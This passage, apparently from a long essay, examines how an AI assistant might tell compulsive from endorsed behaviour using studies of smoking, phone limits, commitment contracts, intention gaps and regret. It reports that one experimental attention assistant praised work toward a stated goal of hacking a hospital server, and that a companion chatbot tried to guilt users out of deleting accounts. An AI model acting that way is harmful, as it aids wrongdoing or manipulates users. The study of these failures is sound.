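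An obvious alternative is to infer her goals and her mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't do this. They treat a person as a goal combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, biases included. For any behavior and any goal, some planner connects the two. All of these readings fit Mara's log perfectly:

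- She wants to do exactly what she does, late nights included, and chooses flawlessly.
- She has no goals, and her planner would produce the same actions whatever she wanted.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

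Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that this approach fails too. Adding a few lines to a program that describes Mara's behavior turns it into any of the three readings above, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of her behavior can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the sensible reading, whatever it is, gives another reading that fits equally well and is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is more complex than the three silly ones because it must include many details of human biases.

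In practice, people regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what humans want and how they go wrong, and that these do not come from observation alone. An assistant could use such assumptions to rule out that Mara hates everything she does. They are less helpful for telling whether she is content or can't stop, because both are ordinary in people.

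Knowing what kind of mistake someone makes isn't enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount hyperbolically, which means dividing a benefit or cost by a number that grows with the delay. Such people can reverse their own plans, as Mara does when she plans at noon to sleep and then plays at midnight. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone buys a gym membership to exercise, but once they have it they prefer to go home.

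Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who knows exactly how such a person discounts still can't generally learn enough from their behavior to work out what would be best for them. "Best" is also hard to define, because the person judged it differently when they signed up than when they went home.

### What breaks the tie

Changing the situation can give more information. Suppose the chess site adds a pause after every game, so the chance that impulse makes Mara play another falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The contented Mara still plays ten games because she wants all of them, while the Mara who cannot stop goes from ten games to two. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could use breaks this way, and add that users often leaving right after a break is further evidence that the content is especially moreish.

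*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, a 2024 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, cites work showing that observations from several environments can narrow down what a person wants, but that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to large errors. The pause is informative only if it gives the reflective system a chance to decide. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a designer has to make some assumption like this, since the data can't supply it.

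An assistant can also ask Mara how many games she had wanted to play. The contented Mara would say about ten, and the other would say one. Her answer is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it, and an observer needs some assumption about how her words relate to what she wants. One fairly modest assumption is that people who say they wanted to stop usually did want to. But Armstrong and Mindermann mention that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so a single answer is not conclusive.

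Mara may also try to restrict her own future choices. Becker and Murphy contrast their theory with theories of a divided self, in which one side makes commitments to weaken the other. One of their examples is signing up for a course to quit smoking, but this doesn't clearly favor the divided self, because their own theory allows a rational addict to spend money to reduce the effects of past use. A lock that shuts Mara out of the chess site at midnight is harder to explain with their theory, because she wouldn't need the lock if she expected to follow her own plan. Gruber and Köszegi cite smokers' demand for self-control devices and their failure to quit when they say they want to as reasons to doubt that smokers are consistent.

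## Failed attempts to cut down and self-imposed limits

A midnight lock would suggest that Mara does not trust herself to follow her own plan. A more common sign of the same thing is that she has tried to play less and hasn't managed it. The number of hours she plays tells an observer little about either half of the definition of compulsion, but a failed attempt seems to bear on both. The inference goes like this:

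1. Mara has tried to play less.
2. People who try to do less of something want their desire for it not to move them, so Mara does not endorse playing as much as she does.
3. She has failed more than once.
4. People who repeatedly fail at something they are trying to do have impaired control over it.

If all of this is true, Mara is playing compulsively. But people try to cut down for reasons that have little to do with whether they endorse the activity, and they fail for reasons other than a lack of control.

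### What trying shows

Some of what people call attempts to cut down hardly count as attempts, and smoking researchers have to account for this when they write their questions. *Association of prevalence of electronic cigarette use with smoking cessation* uses an English survey that asks only about "serious" attempts, which it defines for respondents as deciding to try to make sure they never smoked again. Mara's remark in April that she wanted to be in bed by midnight might not pass a test like that. It could have been a resolution or the kind of thing people say when they are tired.

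Other attempts are serious but made for someone else. Suppose Mara's partner complains about the light from her laptop, and she promises to stop playing chess at eleven. If she has thought about it and would rather her partner slept well than play another game, she really does want to resist her desire to play. If she only wants the complaints to stop, her promise would sound the same, but she might happily play until two whenever her partner is away.

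People also cut down on things they fully endorse. Frankfurt's willing addict might abstain for a week so the next dose feels stronger. Mara might take a few days off chess to be fresh for a tournament, then start again early because she misses playing.

Even a sincere attempt to quit may be a poor measure of how compulsive an activity is. *E-cigarette use and smoking reduction or cessation* followed 2,454 American smokers for a year, during which 43.6% tried to quit. Lighter smokers were more likely to try than heavier ones (48.7% against 37.3%), and people who smoked within half an hour of waking were less likely to try than people who waited longer (40.6% against 45.3%). If heavy smoking were a good proxy for compulsion, an attempt to quit would have a likelihood ratio of 37.3/48.7, or about 0.77, and would be weak evidence *against* compulsion.

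Heavy use isn't a very good proxy for compulsion, since some heavy smokers smoke willingly. But others have probably stopped trying to cut down because they expect to fail. An assistant that looked only for attempts to cut down would miss them, and they may be among the people with the least control.

### What failing shows

Most attempts to quit smoking fail. In *Estimating the number of quit attempts it takes to quit smoking successfully*, Chaiton, Diemert and colleagues (2016) estimated how many attempts a smoker should expect to make before succeeding. They used data on 1,277 Ontario smokers who had tried to quit and were surveyed every six months for up to three years. The estimates depended heavily on the assumptions, and the lowest was 6.1. The Hospitalist reports that the conventional figure is five to seven, but that the real average may be closer to 30.

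The conventional figure came from asking people who had quit how many attempts it took. This left out everyone still trying, and people are bad at remembering attempts from decades ago.

A few smokers make a very large number of attempts to quit, which raises the average, so an average of 30 may overstate how often a typical smoker tries and fails. In *Use of e-Cigarettes in Cigarette Smoking Cessation*, an analysis of a trial of two smartphone apps for quitting, one group of participants reported an average of 5.6 attempts in three months but a median of 2.

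Someone who has already failed will probably fail again. Jackson, West and Brown (2020), in *If at first you don't succeed, when should you try again?*, studied 823 smokers who tried again after failing to quit. Between 14% and 19% succeeded, depending on how long they had waited, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Repeated failures to cut down are stronger evidence of compulsion than a single failure. Suppose, with made-up figures, that ordinary chess players who try to cut down succeed half the time, and compulsive players succeed one time in ten. A single failure is then 1.8 times as likely from a compulsive player (90% versus 50%). If the attempts are independent, three failures in a row are about 5.8 times as likely (1.8³). Chaiton's best estimate allows for success rates that fell over successive attempts, as one would expect if people who find quitting easy succeed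 early and later attempts increasingly come from people who find it hard.

Real attempts are not independent, though. If Mara makes three resolutions during one bad month at work and breaks them all because of work, the three failures should count as little more evidence than one.

Counting attempts also doesn't separate how hard someone finds it to quit from how much they want to. *Characteristics and Predictors of Abstinence Among Smokers of a Smoking Cessation Clinic*, a study from Hunan in China, found that smokers who had made more previous attempts were more likely to succeed, while *Prevalence and predictors of smoking cessation among smokers receiving smoking cessation intervention*, from Qatar, found that those who had made fewer were. The Qatar study counted attempts since a patient's first visit to the clinic, so a patient who quit at once had no reason to make any more, which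 may explain some of the disagreement. But a long history of attempts could plausibly point in both directions, since someone who has tried eight times finds quitting hard and also clearly wants to quit. An assistant trying to tell whether Mara endorses her late nights may learn more from her repeated attempts to cut back than from the fact that they failed.

People can also fail because their goal is partly outside their control. People who lose weight get hungrier, and their bodies burn less energy, so many diets fail even when the dieter has ordinary self-control. In one study of people who bet money on their own weight loss, only 20% won. A dieter can control what she eats more directly than what she weighs. Mara has a similar problem if her goal is to be asleep by midnight, since she could close the laptop at eleven and lie awake until one. "No new games after eleven" would be a better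 test, because keeping to it depends only on what she does.

Finally, an assistant is likely to hear about more failures than successes. Suppose 100 users decide to cut down on something and half of them manage it. If 30 of the 50 who fail mention it to the assistant, but only 5 of the 50 who succeed do, the assistant hears about 35 attempts, 30 of them failures. It would conclude that 86% of attempts fail, when the true figure is 50%. The older smoking studies had the opposite bias, because their data came only from people who had succeeded.

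### Relapse in accounts of chatbot use

An assistant sees chatbot conversations more directly than any other activity, and two groups of researchers have collected accounts from people who say they can't stop having them. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied posts about Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. They searched its Reddit forum for words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy", and used a language model to pick out posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. They checked these by hand and kept 318 posts from 291 accounts.

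In 60 of the posts (18.9%), teenagers were frustrated with their own use, often because they wanted to stop and couldn't. In 36, they asked for advice on quitting. Only 15 posts (4.7%) described a relapse after quitting for a while. These follow a fairly consistent pattern, in which the teenager deletes the app in a moment of clarity, feels low a few days or weeks later, and installs it again. Some had done this many times.

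Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, collected 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, without restricting them to teenagers. Of these entries, 197 reported symptoms, and 45 of those (22.8%) reported relapse. This percentage is not directly comparable with the 4.7% figure, because Shen and colleagues defined relapse as being unable to cut down voluntarily, which is broader than quitting and returning, and they left out entries without symptoms. As a share of all 334 entries, it is 13.5%.

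They also recorded which methods of quitting people found helpful. Simply stopping or cutting back, often by deleting the app or account, was described as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Replacing the chatbot with a hobby or something similar to the chatbot, such as writing stories or role-playing with people, was helpful in 18 of 19 entries. The numbers are small, and people may be more inclined to write about a hobby that worked, but the results suggest that failing to quit by willpower alone doesn't show that a person couldn't quit by other means. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly found 18 posts by teenagers whose use had fallen once they made friends, started a relationship or got busy with other things. These findings fit Pickard's emphasis on the alternatives a person has.

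The product can also make quitting harder. Shen and colleagues quote a message in which Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". If someone then decides not to delete their account, the failure to quit is partly evidence of the message's effect.

Neither study shows how common any of this is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched a forum with more than 2.5 million members, but only for posts containing words that people use when they are worried about themselves. Someone who deleted the app, missed it, and happily reinstalled it would have had little reason to write "addicted" or "unhealthy", and someone who cut down without trouble may never have posted. Without those people, we can't use the posts to estimate a likelihood ratio for relapse. The posts are also self-reports, which nobody checked against usage logs.

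A few posters weren't sure that they had a problem. One teenager asked whether spending a lot of time on the app was really bad if it brought them joy. A search for posts about addiction will return that question along with pleas for help, but the teenager could easily be someone who endorses their use and has heard that it's bad.

### Limits that people set for themselves

People who expect to fail at cutting down may limit their own later choices or attach penalties to them. Economists call such a limit or penalty a commitment device, and they often treat demand for one as evidence of a self-control problem.

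Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran the largest test on something like Mara's problem, reported in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes of use a day. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, so that some participants got both and some got neither.

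One treatment paid participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had no bonus, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, the effect of past use on present use that Becker and Murphy describe. Habit formation doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.

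Participants had three weeks' notice of the bonus, so they could have started cutting down early, as smokers did before a cigarette tax. They predicted quite accurately that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they barely cut their use beforehand. The reduction was only about 12% of what the researchers' model implies for people who fully take their habits into account. So people may understand how their habits work and still not act on it.

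The other treatment was a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants couldn't raise it when they ran out of time. Most could "snooze" a limit, but some had to wait up to 20 minutes before the app opened again. Nobody paid them to use the tool, yet 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

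The limits reduced phone use, but by less than participants had intended. Strict adherence would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. Their use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, or 16%, mainly because they snoozed the limits. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on the phone.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much less people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. They assumed that the tool removes these problems completely, so the direct effect is the 22 minutes. But using the apps less today also weakens the desire to use them tomorrow, and as this builds up, the total effect reaches 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. The assumption about the tool is conservative, because people who snooze their limits evidently still have some problem with self-control.

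The 31% is a share of minutes, not the share of people who are addicted. A self-control problem in this model means using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, which includes ordinary temptation. In a June policy brief on their experiment, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also point out that people can use something more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. Mara, for example, could regret the third hour of chess every night and endorse the first two.

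The brief describes several limitations. The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic and before short videos became so popular, and the participants were not representative of American adults. The surveys also asked participants how long they would ideally spend on each app and encouraged them to set their limits accordingly. The researchers think that offering the tool alone would have had less effect.

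This guidance matters if limits are to be used as a signal of compulsion. Before the experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and hardly anyone said too little. If the same was true of the group that got the tool, at least three in ten of that group set a binding limit without having said they used their phones too much. Because 89% of the group set limits, having set one does little to distinguish compulsive users from the others. Suppose that 10 of every 100 participants were acting compulsively and that all 10 set limits. Then 79 of the other 90 also set limits, so compulsive users were only 1.14 times as likely as the others to set one (the likelihood ratio).

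According to the brief, most phones and platforms offer limits, but people outside the experiment seldom use them, partly because the settings are hard to find. A user who looks for the setting unprompted therefore gives much better evidence than one who says yes to a researcher. Likewise, if an assistant offered to set a limit for Mara and she accepted, it would learn very little.

### Why wanting a commitment is weak evidence

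In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who accept a commitment are trying to control themselves. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can't pay more, so it should appeal only to people who want pressure to exercise. Just under half of the members took it, compared with 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

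The researchers also offered members the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, although very few people need help staying away from the gym. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

Nobody could sensibly want both contracts for self-control. Carrera and colleagues found that the results were not explained by people confusing the two contracts or not paying attention. They think that people often misjudge what an unfamiliar offer is worth to them, and that those who misjudge the most tend to accept both kinds. A general willingness to accept new offers would have the same effect.

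The researchers also measured self-control problems separately, by comparing how often members wanted to go to the gym, expected to go, and actually went. Many members had such problems and were partly aware of them, but this had little to do with who took the contracts. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go, they became less interested in contracts to go more. If wanting a commitment came from knowing one's own weaknesses, the information should have made them more interested.

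Allcott and colleagues reply that their result is more secure because their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about something unfamiliar. People who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems, and a separate estimate, based on what people would pay for the bonus, implied that they saw even larger problems in themselves. Carrera and colleagues themselves cite a study that supports this reply, in which data-entry workers' choice of a commitment was associated with self-control problems only after they had repeated experience with the contracts. Both sides could therefore agree that a limit someone has lived with and chosen again is better evidence than one they accepted once.

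How people behave after they commit might be more informative than their decision to commit. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports an experiment run with a bank in the Philippines, which offered low-income people a savings account with regular deposits. Customers chose their own penalty for missing deposits, usually about a day's wage, to be paid to charity. Of those offered the account, 27% signed up, and 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty.

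John argues that many of the customers who defaulted knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to make them save. Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well, because illness or lost work should have spread them out over time, and most customers either completed the plan or stopped immediately after opening the account. People with more insight into their problem were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Having a self-control problem predicted who defaulted but did not by itself predict who signed up.

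John also compares how often people kept commitments of various kinds in other studies:

| Commitment | Share who accepted | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers lose their savings if they fail a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 34% |
| Savers pay a penalty they chose if they miss deposits (John's experiment) | 27% | 45% |
| People promise to save a future tax refund | 37% | 43% |
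| People pledge not to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Drinkers make a payment depend on passing an alcohol test | 49% when this cost them nothing | 63% |
| Dieters bet on losing weight | All had already bet | 20% |

People break commitments about saving and tax refunds nearly as often as commitments about smoking, and presumably few of those who break the financial ones are compulsive spenders. So one broken limit is not strong evidence of compulsion. But the gym study and John's experiment suggest that people who understand their own weaknesses can be less inclined to commit, so an assistant shouldn't take the absence of limits as a sign that someone is in control.

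### What a telling attempt looks like

An attempt to cut down or a self-imposed limit is much better evidence if the user thought of it without prompting, since people agree to all sorts of things when someone else suggests them. It should concern a specific action, such as starting a game after midnight, so that an observer can tell whether it failed and rule out insomnia or hunger as the cause. The user should also have tried several times, preferably under different circumstances. They should have given up something they value to do it, because then they are less likely to have been half-hearted or just saying what someone wanted to hear.

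Suppose that in September, while asking about an endgame, Mara mentions that she is playing on a new account, her third. She closed her first in May because she kept starting games after midnight and wanted to stop, even though she lost a rating that had taken her four years to earn. Three weeks later she opened a second account, was soon playing past midnight again, and closed that one too.

It's still possible that her partner had threatened to leave, or that her wish to stop comes from her parents' belief that games are for children. But a contented player would have little reason to throw away her rating twice. If 10 in 100 compulsive players ever do something like this, and 1 in 100 others do (again, made-up figures), the likelihood ratio is 10. The assistant could learn almost nothing from the absence of such behavior, because 90 in 100 compulsive players and 99 in 100 others never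 do it, which gives a ratio of 0.91.

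## Stated goals contradicted by behavior

Few people throw away a chess rating to get to bed on time. Many more mention a goal and then act against it, so an assistant that remembers past conversations will see this far more often than a closed account. In April Mara wrote that she wanted to be in bed by midnight, and in June she is pasting in games that started at half past twelve. The inference from this to compulsion goes roughly as follows:

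1. Mara said she wanted to be in bed by midnight.
2. She meant it, and still does.
3. She keeps playing past midnight.
4. People who keep acting against a goal they hold have impaired control.

The assistant can check the first and third premises against its records. The other two are much less certain.

### Five explanations

Compulsion is only one explanation for the late games. Mara may hold the goal but give in to temptation on particular nights, when somebody offers her a rematch or she has had a bad day. She may have changed her mind, perhaps because her job now lets her start at ten. She may never have meant the remark as a plan, and said it the way people say they would like to learn Italian. Or she may have said it because it sounded good just after she told the assistant she had slept for four hours.

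A different observation helps to separate each pair of explanations:

| Explanations | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Compulsion or temptation | Whether she still plays late on ordinary nights, after taking steps to prevent it |
| Compulsion or a change of mind | Whether she still states the goal after a run of late nights |
| Compulsion or an aspiration | Whether she has ever done anything about it, such as setting an alarm |
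| Compulsion or a goal that sounds good | Whether she works toward it when nobody would know |
| Temptation or a change of mind | What bedtime she plans for tomorrow |
| Temptation or an aspiration | Whether she had decided to stop at a certain time that night |
| Temptation or a goal that sounds good | Whether she goes to bed on time when nothing tempting comes up |
| A change of mind or an aspiration | Whether she kept to the goal for a while after stating it |
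| A change of mind or a goal that sounds good | Whether what she says varies with time or with who is listening |
| An aspiration or a goal that sounds good | Whether she would be pleased if the chess site closed at midnight |

The assistant can't make most of these observations from the two facts it started with. It could ask Mara whether the goal still holds, but it would have to interpret her answer too. More than one explanation can also be true, since she might have named midnight to sound sensible and later come to want it.

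### The ordinary gap between intention and action

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), a review of the research, concludes that people act on their intentions only about half the time. Across 422 studies, the average correlation between intentions and later behavior was 0.53, which is large by the standards of psychology. But experiments that changed people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount changed their behavior by only a small-to-medium amount. Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to.

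Newer studies of exercise found similar results. In *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41. *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, found that more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so later.

Many of the causes are mundane. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. People also put things off, have second thoughts, avoid checking their progress because they would rather not know, or talk themselves into an indulgence. They can act out of habit, regardless of what they intended.

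A fairly simple remedy for some of these problems is an if-then plan, which links a situation to a response, for example "if a game ends after eleven, I will close the laptop". A review of 94 studies found that such plans produced a medium-to-large improvement over intention alone. If a plan like this is enough to get Mara to bed, forgetting or habit is a more likely explanation than compulsion.

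People who aren't compulsive also often act against their stated goals, so a contradiction is limited evidence of compulsion. Suppose 1,000 users mention a goal, and 50 of them are compulsive about the activity. If 45 of those 50 act against their goal, and so do half of the other 950, the assistant will see 520 contradictions, 45 of them from compulsive users. A contradiction would then raise the probability of compulsion from 5% to about 9%. These figures are invented except for the half, which is an average over many kinds of behavior and could be quite different for late-night chess.

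### Why side with the statement?

Even if the assistant learns that Mara sincerely wants to be asleep by midnight, it still needs a reason to give her words more weight than her actions. Economists have traditionally done the opposite and inferred people's preferences from their choices. Brown, following Frankfurt, holds that our second-order desires make us who we really are, even when we fail to act on them. On that view, Mara is not being herself when she gives in to a bad habit.

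Many behavioral economists take a position in between. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

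Their main example is Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But this doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment, and if reasoning doesn't settle the question, he makes no error by following his inclination toward the more prominent dish. So even a flawless version of Joe might choose differently depending on the display, in which case Joe has no "true" preference to discover.

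A flawless version of Mara might likewise favor sleep at noon and chess at midnight. The noon view is not necessarily the neutral one. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, even though the delivery time was the same. Mara's remark in April may have depended just as much on how tired she was when she wrote it.

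The best reply is that Mara has said what she wants, while an economist studying Joe has only his choices to go on. An assistant that takes her at her word is relying on an attitude she actually has, and does not need to imagine what a perfect reasoner would choose in her place. Infante and colleagues also concede that a model with two competing systems may be a reasonable way to represent a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They object mainly to extending it to everyday inconsistencies. Their criticism is therefore weakest in the cases most like compulsion, and strongest against an assistant that treats one late night as a mistake.

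Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to respect people's choices without assuming any hidden preferences. They distinguish the options a person has from the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day. Roughly, one option counts as better for someone only if they never choose the other when both are available. If Mara sets a lock at noon that would send her to bed at midnight, but chooses to play when there is no lock, neither going to bed nor playing counts as better for her.

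Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting aside "suspect" choices, which people make when something impairs their ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what they want to do. If Mara's midnight choices are suspect, only her noon choices count, and sleep is better for her. Her remark in April does not count by itself, because it is not a choice, but it could be evidence about which of her choices are suspect.

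Bernheim and Rangel's proposal requires the assistant to know already whether something impairs Mara's control at midnight, which is half of the question of whether she is acting compulsively. The proposal is still useful if the evidence of impairment comes from something other than the choice itself. For example, Mara might lose track of the time or forget that she has a meeting at seven. If the only evidence is that she chose chess, the assistant has no grounds for discarding the choice.

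Sometimes what a person does is better than what they say they should do. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is a kind of theft. Huck decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't, and he blames himself for being weak. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a person and responds to that, even though his principles give it no weight.

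Mara's late games could similarly be a response to something good that her stated goal leaves out, such as the only company she has all day. But readers side with Huck because they already know that slavery is wrong, and nobody has comparable knowledge about whether Mara's third hour of chess is worth more than sleep. An assistant that used Huck's example to dismiss her goal would be substituting its own opinion of chess. The example is a stronger objection to the fourth premise, because Huck fails to do what he sincerely decided to do, yet few people would call his loyalty to Jim a compulsion.

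### Systems that act on the contradiction

Researchers have built assistants that compare what users do with what they said they wanted to do. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim et al., CHI 2026) describes one. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, the model compares the intention with a screenshot and the name of the application in use, and scores how far the user has strayed. If the user seems distracted for four seconds, the assistant sends a polite message suggesting they return to the task, and repeats it every thirty seconds until they do.

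The researchers tested the detector on about 77 hours of recorded activity, spliced together from sessions of different tasks. It classified 87.8% of moments correctly. Almost all the moments it flagged were real distractions, but it missed about a quarter of the distractions. The clarifying questions alone raised accuracy from 80.5% to 87.1%, while simulated user corrections raised it to 84.5%. Many of the detector's errors evidently came from not knowing precisely enough what someone meant to do.

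Twenty-two students and job seekers then used the assistant for a week, a simple reminder of their intention for another week, and a program that only logged their activity for a third week. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder. The same kind of language-model scoring produced these figures and triggered the messages, so the figures are not an independent check. Participants' own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions were also higher with the assistant, at 4.44 to 4.23 out of 5. But across sessions, these ratings correlated only weakly with the model's estimates (−0.20).

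Users gave feedback on 161 of the assistant's judgments and marked 50 (31%) as incorrect. Because users chose when to respond, this is not an error rate. Nine of the 22 users complained about interruptions, and some disliked answering the same questions every session or having to repeat corrections. About half had privacy concerns. One turned the program off when making payments, and another was uneasy when it told them not to get distracted during a private chat.

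The assistant judges activity by the user's stated intention, even when that intention is leisure. If someone says they intend to rest and watch YouTube, it treats opening a work document as a distraction. But it can't tell whether someone who leaves a task has given in to temptation or decided that something else matters more. It also accepts the stated intention without question. When Choi and colleagues entered "hacking into a hospital server" as an intention, it praised activity that served it and discouraged watching a lesson on ethics.

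Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and Compass sometimes suggests a preference based on what they have just watched or disliked. It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference. If too few videos match a "see more" preference, it either finds matching videos and plays them in the background to influence YouTube's recommendations, or inserts them into the feed.

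Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version that left them to update their preferences and realign the feed themselves. Videos that users had said they wanted made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the comparison group did so once in total. One person in that group forgot that the system existed, so people can neglect a stated preference without lacking self-control.

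Compass users reported some errors. One said the early feed contained many irrelevant videos and matched some to the wrong preference, though this improved after two or three sessions. Another expected all of their preferences to be represented equally, but they weren't. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw, but both versions filtered it out, so the trial was a poor test of whether filtering helps.

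It is also unclear how much Compass could do about compulsion. Participants mostly wrote about topics, such as the history of the Beatles or restaurants in New York, and seldom about how they used the feed. Someone could fill a feed with exactly the videos they asked for and still be unable to stop watching. Mara could likewise get more endgame lessons and still be unable to stop at one in the morning.

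### When a stated goal is good evidence

A stated goal, like an attempt to cut down, is better evidence if it is specific, unprompted and repeated. "No new games after eleven on work nights" is more likely to be a plan than "I should sleep more", and if Mara repeats it over several weeks, particularly after breaking it, it is less likely to be a passing mood. A recent goal is also better evidence than an old one, because she has had less time to change her mind.

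These features also make the contradiction more surprising. Sheeran and Webb report that people are more likely to achieve specific goals than vague ones, and more likely to act on intentions that come from their own beliefs than on those that come from social pressure. Stability over time is the best indicator that someone will act on an intention. So if Mara has a goal of this kind and still doesn't act on it, the ordinary gap between intention and action is a weaker explanation.

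Suppose, with made-up figures, that ordinary players act on 50% of the goals they mention, but on 80% of those that are recent, specific, unprompted and repeated, while compulsive players act on only 10% in both cases. Compulsive players are then 1.8 times as likely as ordinary players to fail to act on a goal in general (a likelihood ratio of 90/50), and 4.5 times as likely (90/20) if the goal is recent, specific, unprompted and repeated. A strong habit would lower the 4.5, because intentions predict behavior less well once the behavior is automatic. Mara may have such a habit, since she has been playing every night for months.

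On three consecutive Sundays in October, Mara tells the assistant, unprompted, that she will start no new games after eleven that week because she keeps nodding off in her seven o'clock meetings. Each time, by Wednesday, she has pasted in a game that began after midnight. With the third, she writes that she still means to keep the rule, so she holds the goal even while breaking it. A change of mind and a vague aspiration are now unlikely explanations. Habit and repeated temptation remain possible, since she has not mentioned doing anything that month to make the rule easier to keep.

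## Regret after use

In October, Mara told the assistant what she wanted before each week began. Her opinion the morning after a late night is separate evidence. By Thursday morning she has experienced both the games and the short sleep, so if she still thinks she should have stopped, she isn't overlooking how much fun the games were.

Regret is the judgment that one should have chosen otherwise, along with the unpleasant feeling that accompanies it. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, draw on the psychologists Zeelenberg and Pieters, who describe regret as a form of self-blame. People feel it when they compare their situation with the one they would be in if they had decided differently. Without that comparison, Mara may only be in one of these states, all of which can look like regret in a message sent at breakfast:

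- **Low mood.** She feels flat, perhaps for reasons unconnected with chess.
- **Tiredness.** She slept four hours and feels it, but would do the same again.
- **Disappointment.** She lost a game she had been winning, but doesn't think she was wrong to play it.
- **Shame.** She would hate her colleagues to know she was up until two, but has no complaint of her own about it.

"I'm wrecked today" fits any of these. "I should have stopped after the first game" is regret, provided she means she would choose differently if she could have the night again.

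Zeelenberg and Pieters also separate regret about an outcome from regret about how one decided. If Mara wishes she had slept only after her boss unexpectedly asks her to present at seven, she regrets an outcome. If she had decided to stop at eleven and wishes she had done so, she regrets how she decided, which is more relevant to telling compulsion from endorsed preference.

### The missing step

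Someone who infers compulsion from regret has to make an argument like this:

1. Mara says she should have stopped playing at eleven.
2. She means it as a judgment about her choice, and is not just tired or disappointed.
3. Looking back, then, she does not endorse the later games.
4. She played them anyway, so her control must have been impaired.

The last step doesn't follow, because people regret free choices all the time. Mara may think for ten minutes, move her knight, lose the game because of it, and regret the move for a week. Nobody would say that she was compelled to move the knight. (This also creates a practical problem for the assistant. If it searched her messages for "I should have", it would mostly find remarks about knights.)

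The third step is safer but still limited, because regret shows only what Mara thinks in the morning, and she may have endorsed the games while she was playing them. Regret is therefore evidence about endorsement, and an assistant needs other evidence to learn whether she could control her playing.

### Regret and unwanted use

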